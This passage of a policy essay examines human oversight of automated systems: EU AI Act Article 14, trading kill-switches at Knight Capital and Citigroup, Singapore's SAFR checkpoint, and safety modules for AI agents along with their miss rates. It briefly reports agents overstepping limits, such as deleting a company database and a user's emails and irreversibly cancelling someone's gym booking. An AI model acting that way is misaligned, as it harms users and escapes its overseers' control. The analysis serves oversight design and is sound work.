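| **If a person is genuinely involved** | System stays high-risk | Article normally doesn't apply | Rules don't apply |
| **What the affected person gets** | A competent overseer, and notice that the system is in use | In many cases, a human review on request | Notice, access to information, and usually an opt-out or an appeal to a person |
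| **Starting date** | December 2027 or August 2028 | May 2018 | January 2027 for existing uses |

As the second row shows, a company can avoid other duties under the GDPR and California's rules by adding a reviewer, which gives it a reason to choose the cheapest reviewer who meets the legal standard. The AI Act has no such exemption, but a company that must appoint an overseer under the Act could still treat the role as a formality.

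### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that most such rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions without a human, some required that a human could override the algorithm, and some tried to define meaningful involvement. He argued that nearly all of them assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, which the research suggests they can't do.

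If he is right, the rule does harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by promising that a human will have the last word, even though the promise doesn't improve the algorithm. The human is also easy to blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The operator in Tempe, for example, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had removed the second operator and switched off the car's automatic brakes.

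Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review and reject this justification.

The hospital could gather the evidence by hiding 50 strong applicants near the bottom of various rankings and counting how many its recruiter recovers. If she found 45, her true recovery rate would lie between about 78% and 97%. If she found five, the hospital could not honestly describe her as a safeguard. The trial would take a few days of work, which is little given how many people's applications the system will rank.

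The EU has ended up with roughly the opposite order. Companies may use the systems now, but the EU has postponed the duty of oversight because the standards for it are unfinished. The draft standard's section on testing for automation bias could bring the Act closer to Green's proposal if the final version is demanding enough. Even then, providers of hiring systems would assess their own compliance, without the public review that Green asks for.

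### Overseers and a discriminatory system

The EU's Joint Research Centre has tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). In the experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system that discriminated by gender or one designed to be fair.

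The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

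This supports Green on an important point, because the participants do such work for a living. It doesn't show that they were lazy, since discrimination is very hard to see in a single case. Suppose that half of the qualified applicants are women, and a biased system fills 40% of its shortlist with them instead of 50%. On a shortlist of 30, the recruiter would typically see 12 women instead of 15, which could easily be chance. Over 100 such shortlists, the total would be about 1,200 instead of 1,500, which is very unlikely to be chance. A program that counts the women across all the shortlists would find the problem long before a person who reads CVs one at a time.

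Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the AI Act does not rely on the overseer alone. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as managing risks, checking data for bias and testing accuracy. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a fairer system reduced discrimination. Langer and colleagues likewise describe oversight as dependent on other safety measures, and say organisations must repeatedly evaluate and improve it.

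The legal scholar Johann Laux makes a different reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but wants to treat them as democracies treat officials, who may have the same failings. Democracies design institutions on the assumption that people will fail, for example by having several people decide together and by letting courts review the result.

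Another argument for keeping the rules is that they require the hospital to employ someone with the power to correct the ranking. Without that person, a rejected applicant with a good complaint might find nobody who could act on it. This benefit is modest, but it remains even if the recruiter misses most errors on her own, because the applicant points out the error.

These replies answer the suggestion that oversight rules are pointless, but they don't address Green's demand for evidence or really conflict with it. A legislator could keep Article 14 and also require a provider to show, before sale, what share of planted errors typical overseers catch.

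### Agents that offer no single decision

A recruiter can accept or reject the ranking system's output. Suppose the hospital replaces that system with an agent that searches for candidates, writes to them, answers their questions, sends reminders and offers interview slots. The agent sends reminders mostly to people who reply quickly, and gives the early slots to those who answer first. Each message is harmless and the agent never rejects an applicant, but after three months hardly anyone who cares for small children in the evening has had an interview.

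The hospital could not avoid Article 14 by arguing that no single step was a hiring decision. According to Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat connected AI systems and agents as one high-risk system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. If the hospital built the agent itself, it could also take on a provider's duties, according to Data Protection Report.

Many other agents fall outside Article 14. Fixing a login problem or tidying an inbox isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the article would probably not have applied to the agents that deleted PocketOS's database and Summer Yue's emails. In any case, private users have no duty of oversight under the Act, as Anne Lauber-Rönsberg noted in a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues. However, according to Mayer Brown, the draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose agent as high-risk if the seller's documents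 present it as suitable for almost anything and don't exclude high-risk uses.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the usual forms of oversight can't work for such agents. If a person had to approve every message, there would be no reason to have an agent. Reviewing overall patterns in the agent's behavior preserves its autonomy, but the harm has already happened by the time a pattern is visible.

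They propose that people exercise much of their control before the agent starts. The person in charge writes what the paper calls a normative agenda, which sets out the rules, constraints and values the agent must follow and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. Afterwards, the person compares the record of what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda for the next round. At the hospital, the agenda might require that every qualified applicant get the same number of reminders, that a third of the interview slots stay open for late replies, and that the agent alert the recruiter if women make up a smaller share of those invited than of applicants.

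Whether this satisfies Article 14 depends partly on the words "during the period in which they are in use". Rules written once, before launch, look more like design than oversight. Baum and colleagues answer that setting the agenda is part of each use of the agent, because the person revises it after every round and the agent can call for help between rounds. The draft standard seems to leave room for a similar arrangement, since it includes retrospective review as a type of oversight and has a section on cases where real-time human intervention isn't technically feasible.

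They also match their proposal to the Article 14 abilities of understanding the system, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it, but they leave out awareness of automation bias. This omission matters because someone who reads a well-written record of an agent's work may accept it as uncritically as someone who clicks through prompts.

Yan's experiment isn't encouraging either, because people who wrote rules in advance stopped fewer overreaching actions than people who decided case by case. An agenda with firmer rules might do better, but only if something outside the agent enforces them. An agent can lose a written instruction, as Yue's did.

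Baum and colleagues concede that documented agendas and regular inspections could turn into "oversight theatre". Part of their answer is to specify who is responsible when an agent causes harm. The person who sets the agenda owes an explanation to anyone the agent harms within the scope of her role, even if she did nothing wrong, but she deserves blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. If the agent failed to follow a reasonable agenda, its provider also owes an explanation. This would make it harder to hold one reviewer responsible for everything. But their analysis covers only cases with a single person in charge, and most deployers of high-risk systems are companies and public bodies.

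They believe that today's agents don't yet meet the technical conditions for this kind of oversight. They conclude that if high-risk agents need it and nobody can yet provide it, organisations should defer using such agents until someone can. Article 14 arguably supports the same conclusion. It makes no exception for systems that are too fast or too complicated to oversee, so from December 2027 a provider that can't make a new hiring agent effectively overseeable could not lawfully sell it in the EU for that purpose.

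## Automated trading, where safety controls are required first

A firm must have automatic limits in place before it connects a trading program to an American or European exchange, whereas employers in the EU can use hiring systems years before the duty to oversee them applies. Neither the American nor the European trading rules require a person to approve every order, because programs trade too fast for that. The program in the best-known failure made about 1,500 trades a second.

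The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the American rule in November 2010. The rule had applied in full for eight months when that failure happened on 1 August 2012.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

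Knight was adding new code to SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if switched on.

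A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure that required a colleague to check the work. At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them.

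Once the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg on 212 customer orders and turned them into millions of orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, which Knight would have exceeded within a second at the average pace of growth, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the growing positions came from.

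Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. They had the skills and access to intervene, but they didn't know the cause, and Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the losses from growing, even though no one yet understood the fault.

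When the SEC's rule was introduced, Knight had mostly just listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly using test data in live trading, and Knight fixed only that problem. Knight later paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

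### The checks before an order leaves

The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also be designed to reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate another order. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

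The EU's rules are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires firms to test a trading program separately from live trading and to have a person chosen by senior management authorise its launch. Before launch, the firm must also limit the number of securities the program may trade, the size and number of its orders, its positions and the number of markets it may use.

Suppose a trading program generates an order to buy 2,000 shares at €50 each. Before the order leaves the firm, software checks that the price is close enough to the market price, that the €100,000 value and the number of shares aren't unusually large, and that the program isn't sending too many messages. It also checks the firm's risk limits. If the trading desk has used €3 million of a €4 million limit, this order brings the total to €3.1 million. The order counts towards the limits as soon as the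 firm sends it, even if nobody has sold it the shares yet.

If a fault makes the program repeat this order, every copy will pass the checks on price and size. The €4 million limit stops the eleventh copy. The EU also requires a throttle, which disables the system after a set number of repeated executions. If the firm sets that number at five, the program stops after €500,000 of purchases. It then stays off until a designated employee turns it back on, even if no one is available to do so right away. These numbers are invented, because the regulation lets each firm set its own.

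The EU's rules address most of what went wrong at Knight, though they came later and wouldn't have applied to its American trading.

| | EU requirement | Knight on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes to live systems** | A designated person reviews them first | Nobody checked the eighth server |
| **Repeated orders** | System switches off after a set number | Power Peg kept sending orders |
| **Total exposure** | Software blocks orders that endanger the firm's risk limits | The $2 million limit blocked nothing |
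| **Monitoring** | Alerts within five seconds | The screen raised no alerts |
| **Emergencies** | Firm can cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect |

The regulation calls the power in the last row "kill functionality". It doesn't reverse completed trades, and the firm also has to shut down the program, or new orders will replace the cancelled ones.

Even if an alert arrives within five seconds, firms still depend heavily on automatic limits. At Knight's average pace, unwanted positions would grow by about $12 million before the alert, and by another $150 million if someone then took a minute to react.

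### A $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, an order at Citigroup's London business passed through nearly all of these kinds of checks. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value field. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) traced what happened next in its *Final Notice* (2024).

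The trader did check the order's value before continuing. The software normally calculated this value by multiplying the number of units by their price, but the price feed wasn't working, so it used minus 1 as the price. The screen showed minus 58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected for a sale. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the Bank of England's *Final Notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which traders couldn't override. The others were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of them with one click.

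| Check | Effect on the order |
|---|---|
| 711 warnings in a pop-up | Trader overrode all the soft blocks |
| Hard blocks on individual stocks | Stopped $248 billion |
| Confirmation showing a total of $196 billion | Trader clicked OK |
| Missing data and closed markets | Stopped $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended orders worth $163 billion |
| Two monitoring teams | Didn't stop anything |
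| Trader's review of overall positions | Trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. It would have sold much more if the trading program hadn't been set to spread the sales over the whole day. A hard block on the order's total value would have prevented all of the sales. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion at the time of these sales, but the bank hadn't introduced it in London.

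The people who approved commands in Anthropic's August study had no stake in the result. This trader was a professional with the bank's money at risk, and still twice approved an order that was thousands of times too large. One case can't show how often traders do this, but it shows that even an expert who is responsible for the outcome may not read 711 warnings.

The monitoring teams did not catch the order in time either. The people who normally watched such orders were on leave, so another desk had taken over eight minutes before the trader placed the order. It received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds. As prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why, without realising that the cause was on their own screens. A second team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team did not email the first team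 until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

Comparing two numbers finally worked. The trader expected the bank's overall position to be about $1.1 billion above zero, but it was $800 million below zero and falling fast. Like the plot of the fly's legs, this comparison was something an expert could interpret at a glance, but it came after 11 minutes of selling.

### Setting limits, judging alerts and stopping

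People have to set the limits that these controls enforce. In London, Citigroup had allowed up to $2 billion per stock in a single order, and it cut this to $250 million after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and then didn't review it for two years. Raising it probably made sense at the time, because a tight limit in a volatile market stops many legitimate orders, but a temporary change like this needs an end date.

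Poorly managed controls are a common weakness. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms set unreasonable limits or have no proper procedure for changing them during the day. European regulators examined firms' automatic checks in 2024. Most firms had them, but practice was "often divergent and not always robust", according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator.

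People also have to decide what to do with an order the software has stopped. In the EU, a firm may release one only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk department must verify the release and a designated person must authorise it. For soft blocks, FINRA recommends that staff follow written steps and record why they released an order, and that a supervisor separately review their reasons. These steps take much more effort than clicking "override", so they are practical only if the limits don't stop too many harmless orders.

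Staff need the authority to stop a trading program as well as the technical means to do it. EU rules require both the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor trading as it happens. Risk and compliance staff must know enough about the programs to follow up on alerts, and they must have the authority to challenge the traders. Firms must also plan how to shut a program down without disrupting the market, since an abrupt stop can leave them with half-finished trades.

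A firm can't avoid these rules by having a person approve each order. ESMA says that trading is still algorithmic if a program determines an order's timing, price or quantity, even when a person authorises it. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI treat human review the same way.

### When harm has no order size

A working $2 million limit would have stopped Knight's orders whatever the cause, without staff or software having to identify Power Peg. Such limits are possible because trading risk can be measured in money, so a firm can add up millions of trades and compare the total with what it can afford to lose.

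The bookkeeper's payment agent fits this model fairly well. Her firm could cap each payment at €2,000 and total payments at €20,000 a day. But a fraudulent invoice for €1,500 would fall within both limits. To catch it, the software would also have to compare the account number on the invoice with the one on file, which is just as easy to automate.

Emails and commands are harder to limit than trades. A one-line email that reveals a trade secret can do more harm than a thousand newsletters, and there is no obvious way to add the harm from an email to the harm from a deleted file and compare the total with a limit. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database needed only one command, so a cap on the number of commands wouldn't have stopped it.

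Simple rules can still prevent some of this harm. SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, a commentary on agents in finance, describes a man in Melbourne who asked his agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled the booking of the person ahead of him and couldn't undo it. The request was too small for a size limit to catch, but the gym's server could have refused it by checking whose booking it was. Software can also count an email's recipients or the files an agent has deleted in the past hour. A limit of 20 deletions an hour would have saved most of Summer Yue's emails, though it wouldn't have restored her lost instruction.

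Simple rules can't determine whether an email is misleading or whether the user would have wanted it sent. That takes a person or another AI model, such as the classifier in Claude Code, and both miss some dangerous actions. A working hard limit stops every order above it, but not harmful orders below it. A firm that uses agents therefore needs to know which harms its rules cover and how often its other checks miss the rest.

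Testing requirements are also harder to apply to AI agents. EU firms must retest a trading program after any material change, and ESMA suggests that retraining a machine learning component may count as one. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. Under a similar rule, companies that use agents would have to repeat their tests whenever the provider updates the underlying model. An agent that can read email and run commands also has far more possible behaviours to test than a program that only places orders.

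### Singapore's checkpoint for financial agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a proposal for such agents called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

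SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* (2026) describes four components. The first confirms which registered agent is making the request. The second is a rulebook that supplies the relevant limits, drawn from the law, company policy and the user's own instructions. The third is an engine that compares the proposed action with those rules, and the fourth is a log of the results that nobody can edit undetected. The agent must also state what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence.

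The engine can let the action run, let it run but flag it for review, send it to a person, or refuse it. If the bookkeeper's firm used this system, a €1,500 payment to a supplier's usual account could run automatically. The same payment to a new account could go to the bookkeeper, and the engine could refuse a payment of €50,000. But if nobody had written a rule about new accounts, the fraudulent payment would go through with a complete record of its approval.

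In a note on AI agents in payments, the IMF similarly separates three steps: forming an intention to pay, authorising the payment and settling it. An agent may be useful for deciding what to pay, but fixed rules are still essential elsewhere in the process.

Unlike the trading rules, SAFR is not mandatory. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what future guidance will require.

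Sending too many actions to people for review would also be expensive. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter to The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service agent. He wants banks to collect evidence on where human review catches serious problems and where it only adds delay.

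*Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* in The Business Times reports that several banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Citi, currently block or restrict account access by customers' own agents. The head of MAS has urged the public not to give agents their account details, and MAS is planning a "Know Your Agent" protocol that could eventually make access safe.

Some banks are changing their terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do. The American trading rule instead makes the company that provides access responsible. A broker that lets customers' programs trade through its connection must apply financial limits to their orders and control those limits itself.

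## The proposal to wait until safety modules exist

Trading firms have to install automatic limits before a program may send its first order. Some people want the same order of events for AI agents in general, so that no agent acts on its own until a separate safety module can check, limit or block what it does. The argument runs like this:

1. Agents sometimes make mistakes that nobody can undo.
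2. People can't review an agent's actions as fast as the agent takes them.
3. Written instructions don't reliably keep an agent from a forbidden action.
4. A module outside the agent can enforce limits whatever the agent tries to do.
5. So companies should not let agents act alone until such modules exist, and a qualified operator should decide in the meantime.

*Hornet 7* (Hornby, 2026) comes closest to making the whole argument. In this column, written for the consulting firm AlixPartners and carried by Mondaq, Hornby withdraws his earlier advice to keep a human in the loop and have a kill switch. He thinks the most advanced agents are now too fast and too opaque for people to oversee, and that AI companies released them before the technology to control them was ready. In April 2026 he estimated that this technology was at least a year away. Until it is ready, he recommends that most companies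 keep agents out of work that is both complex and consequential, such as orchestrating payments or giving regulated advice.

Others support parts of the argument without drawing his conclusion. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, agree that a single irreversible transaction can do severe damage. They also agree that training or instructing a model only makes a forbidden action less likely, while software outside the model can rule some actions out. But they conclude that companies can use this software to deploy agents for narrow tasks, even where mistakes are expensive. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, make a similar case for robots. They want safety checks that the robot's AI model can't bypass and that engineers can test and update separately.

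### Waiting and never

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) takes a stronger position, opposing the development of such agents altogether rather than proposing a wait. The paper sorts AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the first level, a program displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between two paths. At the third, it picks tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

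They object only to the top level, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. At the other levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might create a security hole that no developer foresaw, or a process that gets around a guardrail. A better safety module would not obviously change their minds, because they doubt that guardrails would hold.

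It is hard to say which products this rules out. A coding agent writes and runs new code, which puts it at the top level. But if a sandbox (an isolated part of the computer) confines the code, the agent stays within constraints set in advance, and the objection no longer clearly applies. The scope of even a permanent ban therefore depends partly on how well the modules work.

Mitchell and colleagues base their position on an analysis of 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy, rather than measurements of how much harm each level causes. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy, although they accept that an accurate system can save more time as it becomes more autonomous. They think agents under some human control offer a better balance. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people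 discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The Patriot crews in Iraq mostly lacked a second source of information.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) considers a time limit and rejects it because some of its twelve arguments would always apply. But it defines a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight, which an agent that processes refunds doesn't do. The proposal to wait therefore covers many ordinary agents that neither ban would cover, and it would let them run without human oversight once the modules are good enough.

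### One refund request and three kinds of module

Suppose an airline's customer service agent can look up bookings, cancel tickets and pay refunds. A customer who has already flown to Lisbon asks it to cancel the whole return booking. The airline's rule is that the agent can't help if the customer has flown any part of the trip, but the agent overlooks this and tries to cancel. Hong and colleagues observed that agents can make this mistake in a widely used test, where the rule appeared only in the agent's instructions.

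Fixed permissions determine which tools and data an agent may use. If the agent has permission to cancel tickets, this cancellation goes through, because the permission doesn't depend on whether the plane has left. If the airline withdraws the permission, the agent can't make the mistake, but it can't cancel anyone else's ticket either. A sandbox has the same limitation. It can keep the agent away from the airline's payroll, but the agent can't do its job without access to the bookings. The airline could let it work on a copy of the booking system, but then an employee would have to approve each change before it reached the real system.

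A learned checker is a model trained on examples of safe and dangerous behaviour. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one. Before each action, DreamGuard takes the agent's task, latest observation and proposed action, and updates a compact summary of the session so far. It predicts the situation after the action and calculates two scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger that builds up over several steps. Depending on the scores, it lets the action run, holds it or blocks it.

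DreamGuard would probably allow the Lisbon cancellation, because it has no information about the airline's rules and the request looks like any other cancellation. It is better suited to dangers that nobody has written a rule for, such as a leak made up of steps that each look harmless.

With formal rules, a programmer writes the airline's policy as a logical condition, and ordinary software checks it before the agent's action runs. When the agent tries to cancel the booking, the software looks up the flights, finds that one has departed, and blocks the cancellation. It also returns the reason, so the agent can explain the rule to the customer or pass the case to an employee. The check always gives the same result for the same booking, however persuasive the customer is.

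Formal rules can also cover the order of actions. For instance, a rule might bar the agent from using any other tool until the customer has logged in. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Agent-C that turns such rules into logical formulas. It then uses a solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true, to keep the agent from breaking the rules. Agent-C obeyed every rule in tests on retail and airline tasks. AgentSpec, another system the paper cites, prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents.

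### How many rules software can enforce

Hong and colleagues tested whether software could enforce agents' written policies through formal rules, which they call symbolic guardrails. They examined policies for three kinds of agent: an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Software could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. It could enforce 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant.

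Most of the enforceable rules were also simple to enforce. For 88 of the 93, it was enough to check the inputs to a tool, restrict the format of the agent's output, show a fixed message or make the user confirm. The other five needed more complicated methods, such as tracking where a piece of information came from.

The researchers then gave agents the full policy in their instructions, had another language model play the user, and counted the tasks in which an agent broke at least one enforceable rule.

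| Test | Agent's model | Tasks with a broken rule, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, 50 tasks with a manipulative user | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

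With the guardrails switched on, the agents broke none of these rules, because the guardrails are designed to refuse any action that would break one. The agents also completed more tasks, though a stricter system might be expected to get less done. The improvements for the car and the medical records were too large to be chance, while those for the airline could have been. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a reason lets the agent try something else when it would otherwise have finished with the wrong result.

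Both models are well behind the current ones, which probably break fewer rules. The 74% also comes from favourable cases. The researchers started from 80 safety tests for agents, and 85% of these didn't state any requirement precisely enough to verify. None of the 55 tests for general-purpose agents contained verifiable rules for the agent as a whole. Users can ask these agents for anything, so nobody can list what the agents must never do, as an airline can for its refund agent.

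The medical policy was also partly artificial, because a language model wrote it. The researchers left ten of its 34 enforceable rules out of the experiment because they didn't have the medical knowledge those rules required, such as which dosage units suit which drug. One such rule may prevent more harm than several of the easy ones.

The remaining 26% of requirements include keeping to a certain tone, not making things up, and using common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and software can't reliably detect whether a customer has asked. The airline could enforce a rule that blocks compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but this would turn away a customer who asks for "some money back for the delay".

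### What a learned checker catches

A learned checker can handle requests like that, but it makes mistakes. Lin and colleagues trained one, DreamGuard, on agent sessions from a set called SafetyDrift, then evaluated it on other sessions from that set and on three other tests. A run here is a whole session, which can include many actions.

| Test | Main danger | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs interrupted |
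|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | Risk that builds up over many steps | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | Hidden instructions in what the agent reads | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | Direct and indirect attacks | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | Data leaks and misuse of credentials | 77.2% | 9.8% |

DreamGuard missed about 4% of unsafe runs on the kind of data it was trained on and about a quarter on the other kinds. Someone who saw only the first row would think that a suitable module already exists. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they set DreamGuard's thresholds only on SafetyDrift, and suggest that companies adjust them with data from their own deployments.

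The checker was also connected to a working agent based on GPT-5.1, where it achieved a safety rate of 72.92% and a utility rate of 90.38%. The utility rate measures how much ordinary work the agent still got done. This balance of safety and utility was the best among the checkers compared, but about 27% of cases were still unsafe.

The false alarm rates can't be compared directly with the much lower 0.4% that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's classifier, because Anthropic counted single actions. If a checker wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions and its errors are independent, it interrupts about 18% of harmless 50-action sessions. A company comparing products has to check that the figures use the same unit.

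Speed is no longer an obstacle. DreamGuard takes 25 milliseconds per check on average, so it can check nearly 5,000 actions in the two minutes a person might need for one.

### Who decides in the meantime

If people can't keep up with agents, a qualified operator can't either. The argument therefore undermines its own interim solution unless the company also slows the agents down or restricts what they can do.

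Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which requires enough time to react. In this sense, an operator has lost control if the agent can pay a refund faster than the operator can assess it, even if the agent is not especially intelligent.

Suppose the airline's agents would take 1,000 actions an hour without human approval. If each action has to wait for an operator who makes 30 decisions an hour, the agents run at 3% of their normal speed. Someone who wants to wait for safety modules can reply that a slow agent is still useful, and that refunds can wait a few hours. This is a good answer for refunds, but not for tasks in which delay is dangerous.

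The airline could also let the agents look up bookings freely and stop them only before they cancel a ticket or pay a refund. If those are 3% of all actions, one operator can just about keep up, but only if she takes no breaks. An instruction won't reliably make the agents stop, so the airline needs software that blocks cancellations and refunds until she approves them. The interim solution therefore already depends on a simple safety module, and companies need at least fixed permissions from the first day.

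The length of the wait matters too. Mitchell and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that overseeing agents wears down the overseer. If so, an operator who has approved refunds for three years will be worse at it than when she started, just as the agents' work becomes more complicated. The researchers want developers to give overseers' needs as much weight as the agents' capabilities. A plan to wait that doesn't address the operator's working conditions relies on someone whose judgement may be getting worse.

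### How good a module has to be

Safety modules exist today, in the sense that a company can install one this afternoon. The proposal needs a threshold that says when a module is good enough. The threshold follows from how much harm the company, or a regulator on behalf of the people affected, is prepared to accept:

> highest tolerable miss rate = accepted harm ÷ (number of actions × share that are dangerous × average harm per missed action)

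Suppose the airline's agents take a million actions a year and, as in the coding example, 100 of them are dangerous. If the airline accepts €50,000 of harm a year, the threshold depends on how much each missed dangerous action costs.

| Average harm per missed action | Misses allowed per year | Highest tolerable miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 50 | 50% |
| €10,000 | 5 | 5% |
| €1 million | 0.05 (one in 20 years) | 0.05% |

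DreamGuard missed roughly a quarter of dangerous actions in three of its tests. A module with that miss rate would be good enough for minor mistakes, such as wrongly waived baggage fees, but far too weak for serious ones, such as leaked passport numbers.

The threshold also changes over time. If the airline runs ten times as many agents next year, it has to divide each of these miss rates by ten. If a new model makes half as many dangerous attempts, the airline can double the miss rates. An attacker who discovers that the agent pays refunds can raise the share of dangerous actions overnight.

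A low miss rate is of little use if the module blocks too many safe runs. Lin and colleagues built a version of DreamGuard without one of its training stages. It caught every unsafe run in ASSE-Security but also interrupted 92% of the safe ones. So the threshold also needs to include the highest false alarm rate at which the agent is still useful.

Someone also has to show that the module meets the threshold. If it catches all of 60 dangerous test actions, the airline can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of actions like those. To show a miss rate below 0.05% with the same confidence, it would have to catch all of about 6,000. Testing a learned checker is therefore hardly practical for the most expensive mistakes. A formal rule has an advantage there because engineers can examine its logic directly.

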